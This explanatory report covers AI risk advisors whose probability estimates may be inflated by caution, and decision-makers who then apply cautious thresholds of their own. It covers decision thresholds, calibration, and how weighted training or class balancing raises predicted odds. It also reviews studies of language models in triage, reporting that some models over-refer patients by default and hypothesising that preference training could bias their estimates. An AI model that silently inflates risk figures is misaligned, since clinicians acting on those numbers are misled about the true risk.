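# Compounded caution: when an AI advisor overstates risk and the person it advises is already cautious

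## How a risk estimate becomes a decision

Compounded caution is a problem that can arise when one party estimates a risk and another decides what to do about it. A person who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm will act on a fairly low probability, and is often right to. But whoever supplied the probability may already have increased it out of the same fear. Regulators and their critics argued about a version of this problem long before language models existed. It now applies to AI because AI systems supply risk estimates to people who have to act on them.

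Suppose a nurse on a medical advice line is talking to a man with chest pain. The nurse types in his age, symptoms and history, and an AI system estimates a 12% chance that he needs emergency care. The nurse must either send him to the emergency department or tell him to see his own doctor in a day or two. Here the AI system is the advisor and the nurse is the decision-maker. In other settings the decision-maker could be a surgeon, a regulator or an automated policy.

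Hospitals already use software much like this. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied a system that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. It estimates each arriving patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed, and converts those risks into a recommended urgency level from 1 to 5. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is above a threshold that someone chose in advance, the system recommends one of the two most urgent levels. The nurse sees the recommended level and a short explanation, and may overrule the system.

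### The probability and the costs

The nurse's decision depends on the probability of an emergency, which is a claim about the patient, and on a judgment about how bad each possible mistake would be. Two nurses can agree that the probability is 12% and still decide differently, because one dreads missing a heart attack and the other knows that the hospital has no free beds. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of medical triage on this distinction.

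The nurse can make two kinds of mistake. Under-triage (a miss, or false negative) is keeping home a patient who needed emergency care. Over-triage (a false alarm, or false positive) is sending in a patient who did not need to go. The cost ratio, *r*, is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. A nurse with a cost ratio of 10 considers one missed emergency as bad as ten needless trips to hospital.

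In medicine, the cost ratio is usually well above 1. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the American College of Surgeons asks for under-triage of no more than 5% in trauma care but suggests that over-triage of up to 35% may be acceptable. Those rates cover different groups of patients, so dividing one by the other does not give a cost ratio. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues point out that different trade-offs may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight, so no single ratio is right everywhere.

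An experiment by Yamin and colleagues shows why it helps to consider probability and costs separately. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of clear emergencies in a set of written cases, while sending in about 10% of the patients who were not emergencies. That result looks like poor medical knowledge. Yamin and colleagues gave the same cases to GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service. In separate conversations, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs, and for a recommendation. By comparing the answers across many cases, they could work out how high the probability had to be before the model recommended emergency care, and therefore which cost ratio best fitted its behaviour.

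GPT-5-mini was good at telling more urgent cases from less urgent ones. When the prompt stated that a miss was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from the weight given to each kind of error, and less from ignorance of medicine. Some of the failure remains unexplained, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers could not test the service itself because the version in question was no longer available.

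### The decision threshold

Given a probability and a cost ratio, sending the patient in becomes the better choice at a definite point. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three-line derivation in this form.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Sending the patient in is a mistake only if there is no emergency, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost (the average over many such patients) is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Waiting is a mistake only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. The nurse should be indifferent when the two are equal:

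(1 − *p*) × *F* = *p* × *M*

*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by *F*, and writing *r* for *M* / *F*, gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + *r*)

This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is expected to do less harm than not acting. If the two errors are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

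Suppose exactly one of eleven callers has an emergency, and count a needless trip as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 10. Sending all eleven causes ten needless trips and sending none causes one miss, so the total harm is 10 either way. The threshold for sending a caller is therefore a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9%. The man with chest pain has a 12% risk, a little above the threshold, so the nurse should send him because the expected harm is 0.88 if he goes and 1.2 if he waits. At a 5% risk, the figures would be 0.95 and 0.5, and he should stay at home.

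The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the rule also applies outside hospitals. In one case used by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, a university decides whether to offer academic support to a struggling student. Unneeded support counts as a loss of 100 and a preventable dropout as a loss of 1,000, which again gives a threshold of 0.091.

Under this rule, if a nurse sends in patients right at the 9.1% threshold, ten out of eleven will turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, and the nurse will still have chosen well. A large number of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that someone is too cautious. To judge that, we need to know how much worse missing a serious case is than sending someone in needlessly, and whether the probabilities were right.

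Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the threshold approach to medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. The idea of combining probabilities with the values of outcomes was much older; *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, traces it back to Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. Pauker and Kassirer applied it to the common problem of whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, when the treatment is effective but can hurt people who do not need it. *The threshold model revisited*, by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), restates their formula as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is what a sick patient gains from treatment and *H* is the harm that treatment does to a patient without the disease. A sick patient who goes untreated loses *B*, and a healthy patient who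 gets treated suffers *H*, so *B*/*H* is the same as the cost ratio.

The formula explains why doctors need less certainty to treat some diseases than others. They will treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

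Five years later Pauker and Kassirer added the option of ordering a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds instead of one. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. The lower threshold can be very low. For a blood clot in the lung, *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* cites 1.8%. Below that level even a simple blood test does more harm than good, because a positive result would oblige the doctor to order a CT scan whose risks outweigh its benefits for such patients.

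Clinicians have never followed the model very closely. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that its thresholds often look implausible compared with the ones doctors use, and Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and struggle to put values on outcomes. These are serious obstacles to using the formula at a bedside, but they matter less when it is used as a benchmark, as it mainly is in this report. The formula gives the point at which a person with a stated cost ratio ought to act, so it can be used to measure how far someone has strayed from that point.

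### Odds

Odds are another way of writing a probability, and they make calculations about caution much simpler. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. A probability of 1/11 gives odds of (1/11) / (10/11) = 0.1, or 1 to 10. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, so odds of 0.25 correspond to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

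In this form, the decision threshold is 1 to *r*. A cost ratio of 10 means acting once the odds reach 1 to 10. We can also infer a person's cost ratio from the threshold they use. If a man would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer (odds of 1 to 4) but not below it, then, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains, he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

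*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is therefore 10%. One of the ten biopsies finds the cancer and the other nine are unnecessary, so the odds are 1 to 9 and the cost ratio is 9, not 10.

Odds also work better than probabilities for scaling up a risk. Doubling a probability of 60% gives 120%, which is meaningless, but doubling the corresponding odds, from 1.5 to 3, gives a probability of 75%. The distinction hardly matters for small risks, because the two numbers are nearly equal. A probability of 2%, for example, corresponds to odds of 0.0204.

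### Calibration and ranking

The threshold rule works only if the advisor that put 12% on the nurse's screen is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the patients a calibrated advisor gives a 12% risk, about 12 in 100 turn out to need emergency care.

Calibration is different from ranking, which is the ability to give higher numbers to patients at higher risk. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it.

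Overstating risk can change decisions even when the advisor ranks patients correctly. Suppose an advisor puts four groups of 100 patients in the right order of risk but reports twice the true risk for each group. The nurse's cost ratio is 10, so the threshold for acting is 9.1%.

| Group | Emergencies per 100 patients | Reported risk | Right decision | Decision on the reported risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
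| A | 2 | 4% | Wait | Wait |
| B | 6 | 12% | Wait | Send |
| C | 12 | 24% | Send | Send |
| D | 30 | 60% | Send | Send |

The doubling changes the decision only for group B, whose true risk is below the threshold and whose reported risk is above it. Sending that group in catches 6 emergencies but causes 94 needless trips. The nurse considers 6 missed emergencies as bad as 60 needless trips, so the advice has made things worse by the equivalent of 34 needless trips.

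Real prediction models show the same effect. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, using results from a validation study of 2 million patients. The models rank patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many.

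A similar gap appears in emergency medicine. In *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared two tools on the same 7,059 patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related condition). They used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set the threshold for further testing at 2%. Their own tool, which looks up past patients with the same characteristics, gave a median risk of 5.5%, while an established regression equation gave 24%. Of all the patients, 8.5% turned out to have the syndrome. The matching tool placed 1,670 patients below the threshold and the equation only 244, although nearly the same share of each group had the syndrome (1.7% and 1.6%). The comparison is less clean than the British one because the matching tool also ranked patients somewhat better.

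The overestimates in these examples could have arisen without anyone being cautious. Van Calster and colleagues list several innocent causes of miscalibration, such as building a model in a hospital where the disease is common and then using it where the disease is rare. Models can also underestimate risk. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten, so that a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy he needs.

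Language models can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, the models' AUCs on the clear-cut cases ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, yet most of the models were poorly calibrated. A high AUC therefore doesn't ensure that a nurse can safely compare the model's estimate with 9.1%. The nurse can't check the calibration from a single patient, who either has an emergency or does not. A precise calibration curve requires hundreds of patients; Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 with the condition and 200 without.

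### Where caution can enter

The threshold formula requires probabilities to be independent of the values of outcomes, as Djulbegovic and colleagues state. They are concerned about diseases that doctors define by the event a treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because that event affects both the probability and the value. Caution can also make the two dependent, but in a different way.

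Caution can enter a decision through the threshold or through the estimate. A nurse who acts at 9.1% instead of 50% is using a cautious threshold, and anyone can dispute the assumption behind it, that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The advisor's developers, or the training they gave it, may also have pushed its probabilities upward because a missed emergency is so much worse than a false alarm. The nurse can't see this adjustment. A reported 12% could be a true 12%, or it could be group B's 6% raised to allow for the danger of a miss. If the estimate has already been raised and the nurse applies the 9.1% threshold to it, some of the resulting decisions to act would be justified only if a miss were more than 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

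## What it means for a probability to contain caution

When an AI advisor tells a nurse that a man with chest pain has a 12% risk of an emergency, that number contains caution if the advisor overstated the risk because a missed emergency would do harm. Anyone with enough patient records can check whether the number is too high. Finding out why is much harder, because the nurse would see the same 12% whether the overestimate was cautious or accidental.

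### Measuring inflation

The inflation factor, *k*, is the odds that the advisor reports divided by the odds that a calibrated advisor would report from the same information. We can estimate it by counting the emergencies among all the patients whom the advisor gave a 12% chance of having one. If 6 in every 100 had one, the reported odds are 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136, the observed odds are 0.06 / 0.94 = 0.064, and *k* is about 2.1. An estimate is inflated if the advisor presents it as a best estimate (a probability meant to be neither too high nor too low) and *k* is above 1. An inflated estimate contains caution when the advisor would have reported a lower number if missing an emergency were less harmful.

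Whether a probability is inflated depends on what a calibrated advisor would report from the same information. A calibrated advisor that knew only the man's age might report 3%, and one that had also seen his heart tracing might report 40%. Neither number is inflated if it matches how often the outcome occurs in patients who look the same on that information.

A reported risk can be high without being overstated. If 60 of every 100 patients with a reported risk of 60% need emergency care, the number is correct. An upper bound is also fine if it is labeled as one. An advisor might give a best estimate of 6% and add that the risk could plausibly be as high as 12%. The nurse can then compare the 6% with the decision threshold and use the 12% as a reason to ask more questions. If the software displays only the 12%, the nurse will take it for the best estimate and overestimate the risk.

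Wording can be cautious without changing any probability. "This could be a heart attack" is true of a patient with a 0.5% risk and of a patient with a 50% risk. An advisor that tells everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and refuses to estimate anyone's risk, is being cautious without giving a number that could be inflated. A nurse who correctly estimates a patient's risk at 10% and sends the patient in is also being cautious, because she uses a low threshold for sending patients in.

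Random error is easier to confuse with inflation. Suppose an advisor's numbers are too high for some patients and too low for others, but right on average. The patients with the highest numbers will include many whose risk the advisor overestimated by chance, so as a group their reported risks will be too high. Likewise, the reported risks of the patients with the lowest numbers will be too low. Someone who checked only the high numbers would find *k* above 1 and wrongly conclude that the advisor inflates risk. Comparing the average reported risk of all patients with the share who had an emergency helps distinguish the two. They will be equal if the errors cancel out, but the average reported risk will be higher if the advisor inflates risk.

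### Rain forecasts

Weather forecasts are a good test of these distinctions because forecasters issue thousands of probabilities and soon find out whether it rained. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 14 months of forecasts for 42 American locations from the website of The Weather Channel, a television network. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The reported odds were 0.25 and the observed odds were 0.058, so *k* was about 4.3. The channel gave this same-day forecast more often than any other, 4,930 times out of 17,338.

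Random error is an unlikely explanation. It would tend to pull the results for any group of forecasts towards the overall frequency of rain, which was 18%, so the 20% forecasts should have been about right. The average same-day forecast was also too high, at 23.2%. In the warmer half of the year, the average forecast was 26.2%, but it rained 17.6% of the time.

The channel inflated only small chances of rain. Its same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. If it had multiplied all its odds by 4.3, rain would have followed a 50% forecast only 19% of the time. The forecasts therefore misled mainly people who act on small risks. For example, a builder who postpones pouring concrete at a 10% chance of rain would have done so on days when the real chance was about half that.

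The usual explanation is that the channel was protecting itself from angry viewers. In his New York Times Magazine article *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), Nate Silver wrote that people don't mind a nice day after a forecast of rain, but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins their picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the channel, told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble"; *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012) reproduces the remark in full. On this account, the forecasts did contain caution. The channel raised its small probabilities because a miss hurt it more than a false alarm did, though it was considering the harm to itself rather than to the person planning a picnic.

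Bickel and Kim suggest another cause, the channel's forecasting software. Forecasters edited the probability indirectly, by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as a dry forecast, and it seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent. If the software caused the error, the forecasts were inflated but contained no caution. Rose contributed to both explanations, having also helped Bickel and Kim understand how the channel made its forecasts. Both could be true, since a company may be slow to fix a tool whose errors keep its viewers happy.

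Most of the bias later disappeared. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. The Weather Channel's forecasts now slightly understated the chance of rain on average, although those for the next day still slightly overstated it. Tables from the same project show that it rained after 18% of the channel's 20% forecasts in the central states (*TWC Central*) and 14% in the south (*TWC South*), so *k* had fallen to between about 1.1 and 1.5. These figures exclude same-day forecasts, where the earlier study had found the largest average bias in the first week.

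The later study also confirmed that the channel avoided forecasting 50%, because it believed viewers would read that as an admission of ignorance. This distortion was deliberate, but it was not caution, because the channel wasn't trying to avoid failing to predict rain. According to Silver, it rounded some of these forecasts up to 60% and others down to 40%.

### How training can inflate a probability

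Software can pick up a similar bias from its training. In one common case, we can calculate the size of the bias from the training settings.

Developers usually train a risk model by giving each prediction a penalty that depends on the outcome. The most common penalty is the log loss. If the model predicts a probability *q* and the event happens, the penalty is −log *q*. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is −log(1 − *q*). For a group of similar patients, of whom a share *p* have the event, the average penalty is

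−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the ordinary log loss favours honest probabilities.

Now suppose the developers are worried about missed events and count the penalty for each event *w* times. The average penalty becomes

−*wp* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)

To find its lowest point, we set the derivative with respect to *q* to zero and solve for *q*:

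−*wp* / *q* + (1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*) = 0

*wp*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*)*q*

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

Dividing *q* by 1 − *q* gives the odds:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The weight multiplies the odds, so *k* equals *w* at every level of risk. With a weight of 10, a 6% risk becomes 39% and a 30% risk becomes 81%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so a developer who checks only the AUC will not notice the change. The same formula holds for squared error and log loss.

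There can be a good reason for the weighting. Many programs turn a score into a yes or no at 50%, and the weighted score reaches 50% exactly when the true risk reaches 1 / (1 + *w*). For a weight of 10 that is 9.1%, which is the right threshold when missing a case is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The score works well as long as everyone knows it includes this weighting, but a nurse who sees "39%" on a screen probably won't know.

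Often, though, developers give events extra weight only because they are rare. If 1% of patients have a cancer, a model that predicts cancer for nobody is right 99% of the time. To avoid such models, many developers balance the training data until half the cases have the disease. They copy rare cases, discard common ones, or use a method called SMOTE to create artificial cases that lie between real ones. Copying every rare case *w* times gives the same total penalty as giving it a weight of *w*. Balancing should therefore multiply the predicted odds by roughly the ratio of patients without the disease to patients with it.

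van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, provide the data to check this. They built models that estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant from the woman's age and two features of the tumour. Their training data contained 518 women with a malignant tumour and 2,177 without, a ratio of 4.2. On new patients, the models trained on the original data were well calibrated on average. Those trained on balanced data overstated the odds by a factor of between 3.7 and 4.5, depending on the method.

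The balanced models were no better at ranking, as all the models had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.80. At a cutoff of 50%, the balanced models caught about 70% to 75% of cancers, compared with about 30% for the original models. But the researchers got similar results from the original models by lowering the cutoff to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. In their simulations, 1% of cases had the event. At that rate, the formula predicts that balancing will multiply the odds by 99, and the typical overstatement was at least 90-fold.

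Balancing therefore has the effect of extreme caution without anyone deciding how bad a miss would be, because the weight depends only on how rare the condition is. If a condition affects 1% of patients, a balanced model in effect weights a missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, whether the condition is a deadly cancer or a mild rash.

The problem extends beyond ovarian tumours and simple models. In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain their own, changing only the balance of the data. Balancing didn't improve ranking, and it generally made calibration worse. The paper also describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which machine-learning models trained on balanced data systematically overestimated risk, and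 standard recalibration did not fully correct them.

The formula doesn't hold for every kind of model. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested models made of many decision trees on five public datasets. Giving the rare class extra weight raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.058, while discarding common cases raised it to 0.186. The formula's derivation assumes that the model finds the best-fitting probability for each group of similar cases, which these models may not do. Some of the trees keep splitting the data until nearly every final group contains only one kind of case, and they predict zero for a group with no events, whatever the weight. Knowing how much a particular model inflates risk therefore requires measuring it.

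### Preference training

Preference training could have a similar effect on language models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then train it to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Suppose raters strongly dislike answers that play down a dangerous symptom, but only mildly dislike answers that exaggerate a harmless one. Training would then penalize low estimates more than high ones, as the weighted loss does, and the estimates with the highest reward would be above the true risk.

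This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Raters usually don't know what happened to the patient, so their preferences are not tied to outcomes in the way the derivation requires. They may also reward cautious advice more than high risk estimates. In that case, training would make the model quicker to recommend hospital without changing its probabilities. A good test would be to compare the same model's probabilities, both before and after preference training, with what happened to the patients.

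High estimates from a language model are not enough to show that it is being cautious. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, to predict outcomes from 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. On a given dataset, a model's risk scores were often all too high or all too low, even when it ranked the cases well. The researchers think the models could tell which features mattered but had trouble matching their scores to how common the outcome was. That explanation doesn't involve caution, and it accounts for underestimates as well as overestimates. The models are old, and the scores came from the probabilities they assigned to multiple-choice answers, not from stated percentages. But the study shows that scores can be consistently too high or too low for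 reasons unrelated to how harmful the errors would be.

### Why decisions do not show where the caution is

Suppose two clinics see the same patients. Clinic A uses an advisor that reports twice the true odds of an emergency, and it sends patients to hospital when the reported risk is at least 9.1%. Clinic B uses a calibrated advisor and sends patients to hospital when the reported risk is at least 4.8%.

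| True risk | Risk reported in Clinic A | Clinic A's decision (threshold 9.1%) | Risk reported in Clinic B | Clinic B's decision (threshold 4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.8% | Wait | 3% | Wait |
| 4% | 7.7% | Wait | 4% | Wait |
| 6% | 11.3% | Send | 6% | Send |
| 12% | 21.4% | Send | 12% | Send |

The clinics will make the same decision about every patient. If the true odds are *o*, an advisor with inflation factor *k* reports *k* × *o*, and the clinic acts when that reaches 1/*r*, where *r* is its cost ratio. So it acts when *o* reaches 1 / (*k* × *r*). Only the product of *k* and *r* affects the decision, and here it is 20 for both clinics (2 × 10 in Clinic A and 1 × 20 in Clinic B). We could not work out which clinic had the inflated estimates even from a complete record of who went to hospital.

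This is also a problem for anyone studying an AI system that gives only recommendations. If it sends nearly everyone with chest pain to hospital, it may be overestimating their risk, or it may be estimating the risk correctly and giving great weight to missed emergencies. Yamin and colleagues therefore had to ask GPT-5-mini for probabilities before they could say how much of its triage behaviour came from the weight it gave to each kind of error.

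The difference matters because people use probabilities for more than one decision. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 6% risk, and a hospital manager adds up the reported risks to decide how many emergency beds to prepare. Clinic B's figures give the correct total of 60, while Clinic A's give 113. The difference also matters when staff think their clinic sends in too many people. Clinic B's staff can argue about whether a miss is really 20 times as bad as a needless trip. Clinic A's staff believe they are using a ratio of 10, so discussing their values won't reveal the other factor of 2.

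### Asking for the probability

Researchers can find where the caution is by asking the advisor for probabilities and decisions separately, as Yamin and colleagues did. Together, the answers show the threshold at which the advisor acts. If the outcomes of the cases are already known, comparing the stated probabilities with them also gives *k*.

This method might not work for a language model, because the percentage the model gives when asked may have little to do with whatever produces its recommendations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this by having models judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

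Each domain had 500 cases, and the researchers gave each model 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one of them for an exact probability. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to test the patient. The remaining 12 presented four cost ratios (2, 4, 9 and 19), each as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that assigned each case a single hidden number. They inferred this number from some of the answers and checked how well it predicted the others.

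The hidden number predicted the most capable language models' answers well, and the stated probability was a good substitute for it. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers got from all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent. The point at which they switched to acting depended on how the prompt described the choice, and was often higher when the choice was a bet. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers plotted, and it came closest to the thresholds in its instructions.

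For capable models, then, a stated probability is a reasonable guide to what the model acts on, but it may still be inflated. Smolin and Wilder used the stated probability to set the scale of their hidden number, so they compared the models' reports with their actions and did not test whether the scale matched reality. A model that doubled the odds in every estimate and acted on the doubled figures would look perfectly consistent, and only a comparison with outcomes could detect the doubling.

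One answer per case may also be too few. In a further test on two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The probability a model gives in one conversation can therefore differ from the one behind its recommendation in another, so researchers comparing the two should average over several attempts.

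Outcomes can show that an estimate is inflated, but not that caution is the reason. To test for caution, researchers need to change the consequences of an error and keep the evidence the same. Suppose an advisor reports 12% for the man with chest pain, then 20% when the prompt adds that a missed heart attack would be a catastrophe. The odds have risen by a factor of 1.8 although nothing about the patient has changed, so the advisor has adjusted the probability for how bad a miss would be. Some training methods aim to prevent this.

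An advisor could pass that test and still be cautious if its training had taught it to raise its estimates for dangerous conditions, whatever the prompt mentions. In that case, a better check is to compare its estimates for conditions that are about equally common and equally hard to recognise but differ in how dangerous they are. If the advisor doubles the odds of heart attacks but reports the odds of pulled muscles correctly, caution becomes a much more likely explanation than a general problem with scale.

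## Whether AI advisors overstate risk

There is little direct evidence that AI advisors overstate risk. Researchers have mostly studied what language models recommend, which does not show whether any caution comes from overstated risk. Some models recommend hospital care more readily than necessary, while others recommend that people with emergencies wait. One study in a Turkish intensive care unit compared a model's probabilities with patients' outcomes and found that the model modestly overstated the risk.

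### Probabilities and outcomes

In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Thinking) on the records of 216 patients who had bled around the brain from a burst artery. In the two weeks after such a bleed, part of the brain may lose its blood supply, a dangerous complication that is hard to predict.

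The researchers had the model and two intensive-care specialists assess each patient three times, first using the records from day 1, then adding day 3, then day 5. Neither the model nor the specialists were given the outcome. The model gave a percentage and also rated the risk as low, moderate or high. The specialists used the same ratings but chose one of four broad ranges instead of an exact percentage. A separate panel of doctors decided that 60 patients had had the complication and 141 had not, but could not classify the other 15.

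The model rated the risk "low" in 21.8% of its assessments, compared with about 40% for the specialists. Even among patients who never developed the complication, it rated the risk "low" only 30.5% of the time, while the specialists did so about 53% of the time. The model was no better than the specialists at ranking patients by risk, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.75 compared with 0.71 to 0.76 for the specialists.

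These ratings don't show that the model overestimated anything, because it may reserve "low" for smaller risks than the specialists do. The percentages are more informative. Ay and colleagues fitted a line relating the logarithm of the odds the model reported to the logarithm of the odds they observed. For a calibrated model, this line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is *a*, then

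log(observed odds) = *a* + log(reported odds)

*k* = reported odds / observed odds = e^(−*a*)

None of the three slopes clearly differed from 1, so we can convert each intercept into an approximate inflation factor. For each assessor, the table also gives the number of patients rated "low" risk who had the complication.

| Records used | Approximate *k* (95% interval) | Rated "low" by the model (of 60) | By specialist 1 | By specialist 2 |
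|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.04 (0.75 to 1.44) | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 1.27 (0.92 to 1.76) | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 1.42 (1.02 to 1.97) | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The model's percentages were about right on average when it had only the first day's records. When it had all the records, its odds were about 1.4 times too high, so a true risk of 30% would come out as about 38%. The interval for the 1.4 only just excludes 1, which would mean no overstatement.

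Some of this overestimate may come from excluding the 15 patients whom the panel could not classify. They were the sickest in the group, and all of them died or suffered brain death before doctors could determine whether they had the complication. Without them, 29.9% of patients had the complication. Counting all 15 as cases would raise that to 34.7% and make the model's estimates look less excessive. The researchers also did not vary how harmful a miss would be, so any remaining overestimate may be unrelated to caution. The specialists' ratings don't show how cautious the model should have been, since doctors often overestimate risks too.

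Yamin and colleagues collected many more probabilities in their triage study, but these are harder to interpret. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. Doctors wrote the cases, which were short descriptions of patients. Each description came in 16 versions that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether anything suggested that the symptoms were minor.

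The main analysis used 576 of these versions, of which 64 were clear emergencies. It left out 384 in which the doctors agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant going straight to hospital. A second analysis included those 384, counted them as emergencies, and added 288 textbook cases, for a total of 1,248 versions, 640 of them emergencies. The models still ranked the cases well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94, though not as well as in the main analysis.

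Most of the models were poorly calibrated, so their probabilities could have been too high, too low, or too close together. The paper plots each model's probabilities against the share of patients who needed emergency care, but does not state whether the models overstated or understated risk overall. It notes that the weaker models' probabilities fell within a narrow range. Such estimates tend to be too high for mild cases and too low for serious ones.

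The definition of an emergency could also change the direction of the error. Suppose a model gives a 40% risk to each case in a group of mild and doubtful cases. If the doubtful cases are left out, hardly any of the remaining cases are emergencies, so the model appears to overstate risk. If the doubtful cases count as emergencies and outnumber the mild ones, the model appears to understate it. Because these were written cases, there were no patient outcomes to check, and the only standard was the doctors' opinion.

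An overconfident model also doesn't necessarily overstate risk, because it can be overconfident that a patient is safe. If it gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of being able to wait, and only 70% of them can, it has put the risk at 10% when it is really 30%. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings of the urgency of 16,107 real visits to a German emergency department with the nurses' ratings. Most of the models were more confident in their ratings than their agreement with the nurses justified, but that alone doesn't show that they overstated risk.

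### Cautious choices

There is better evidence that models make cautious choices. Yamin and colleagues inferred the cost ratio each model used when the prompt did not specify one. These default ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious, so the models recommended emergency care even when the probability of an emergency was below 50%. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94% to 100% of the clear emergencies, but also sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to emergency care. In the main set of cases, they missed at most 4 of 64 emergencies and needlessly referred roughly 61 to 143 of the 512 other patients.

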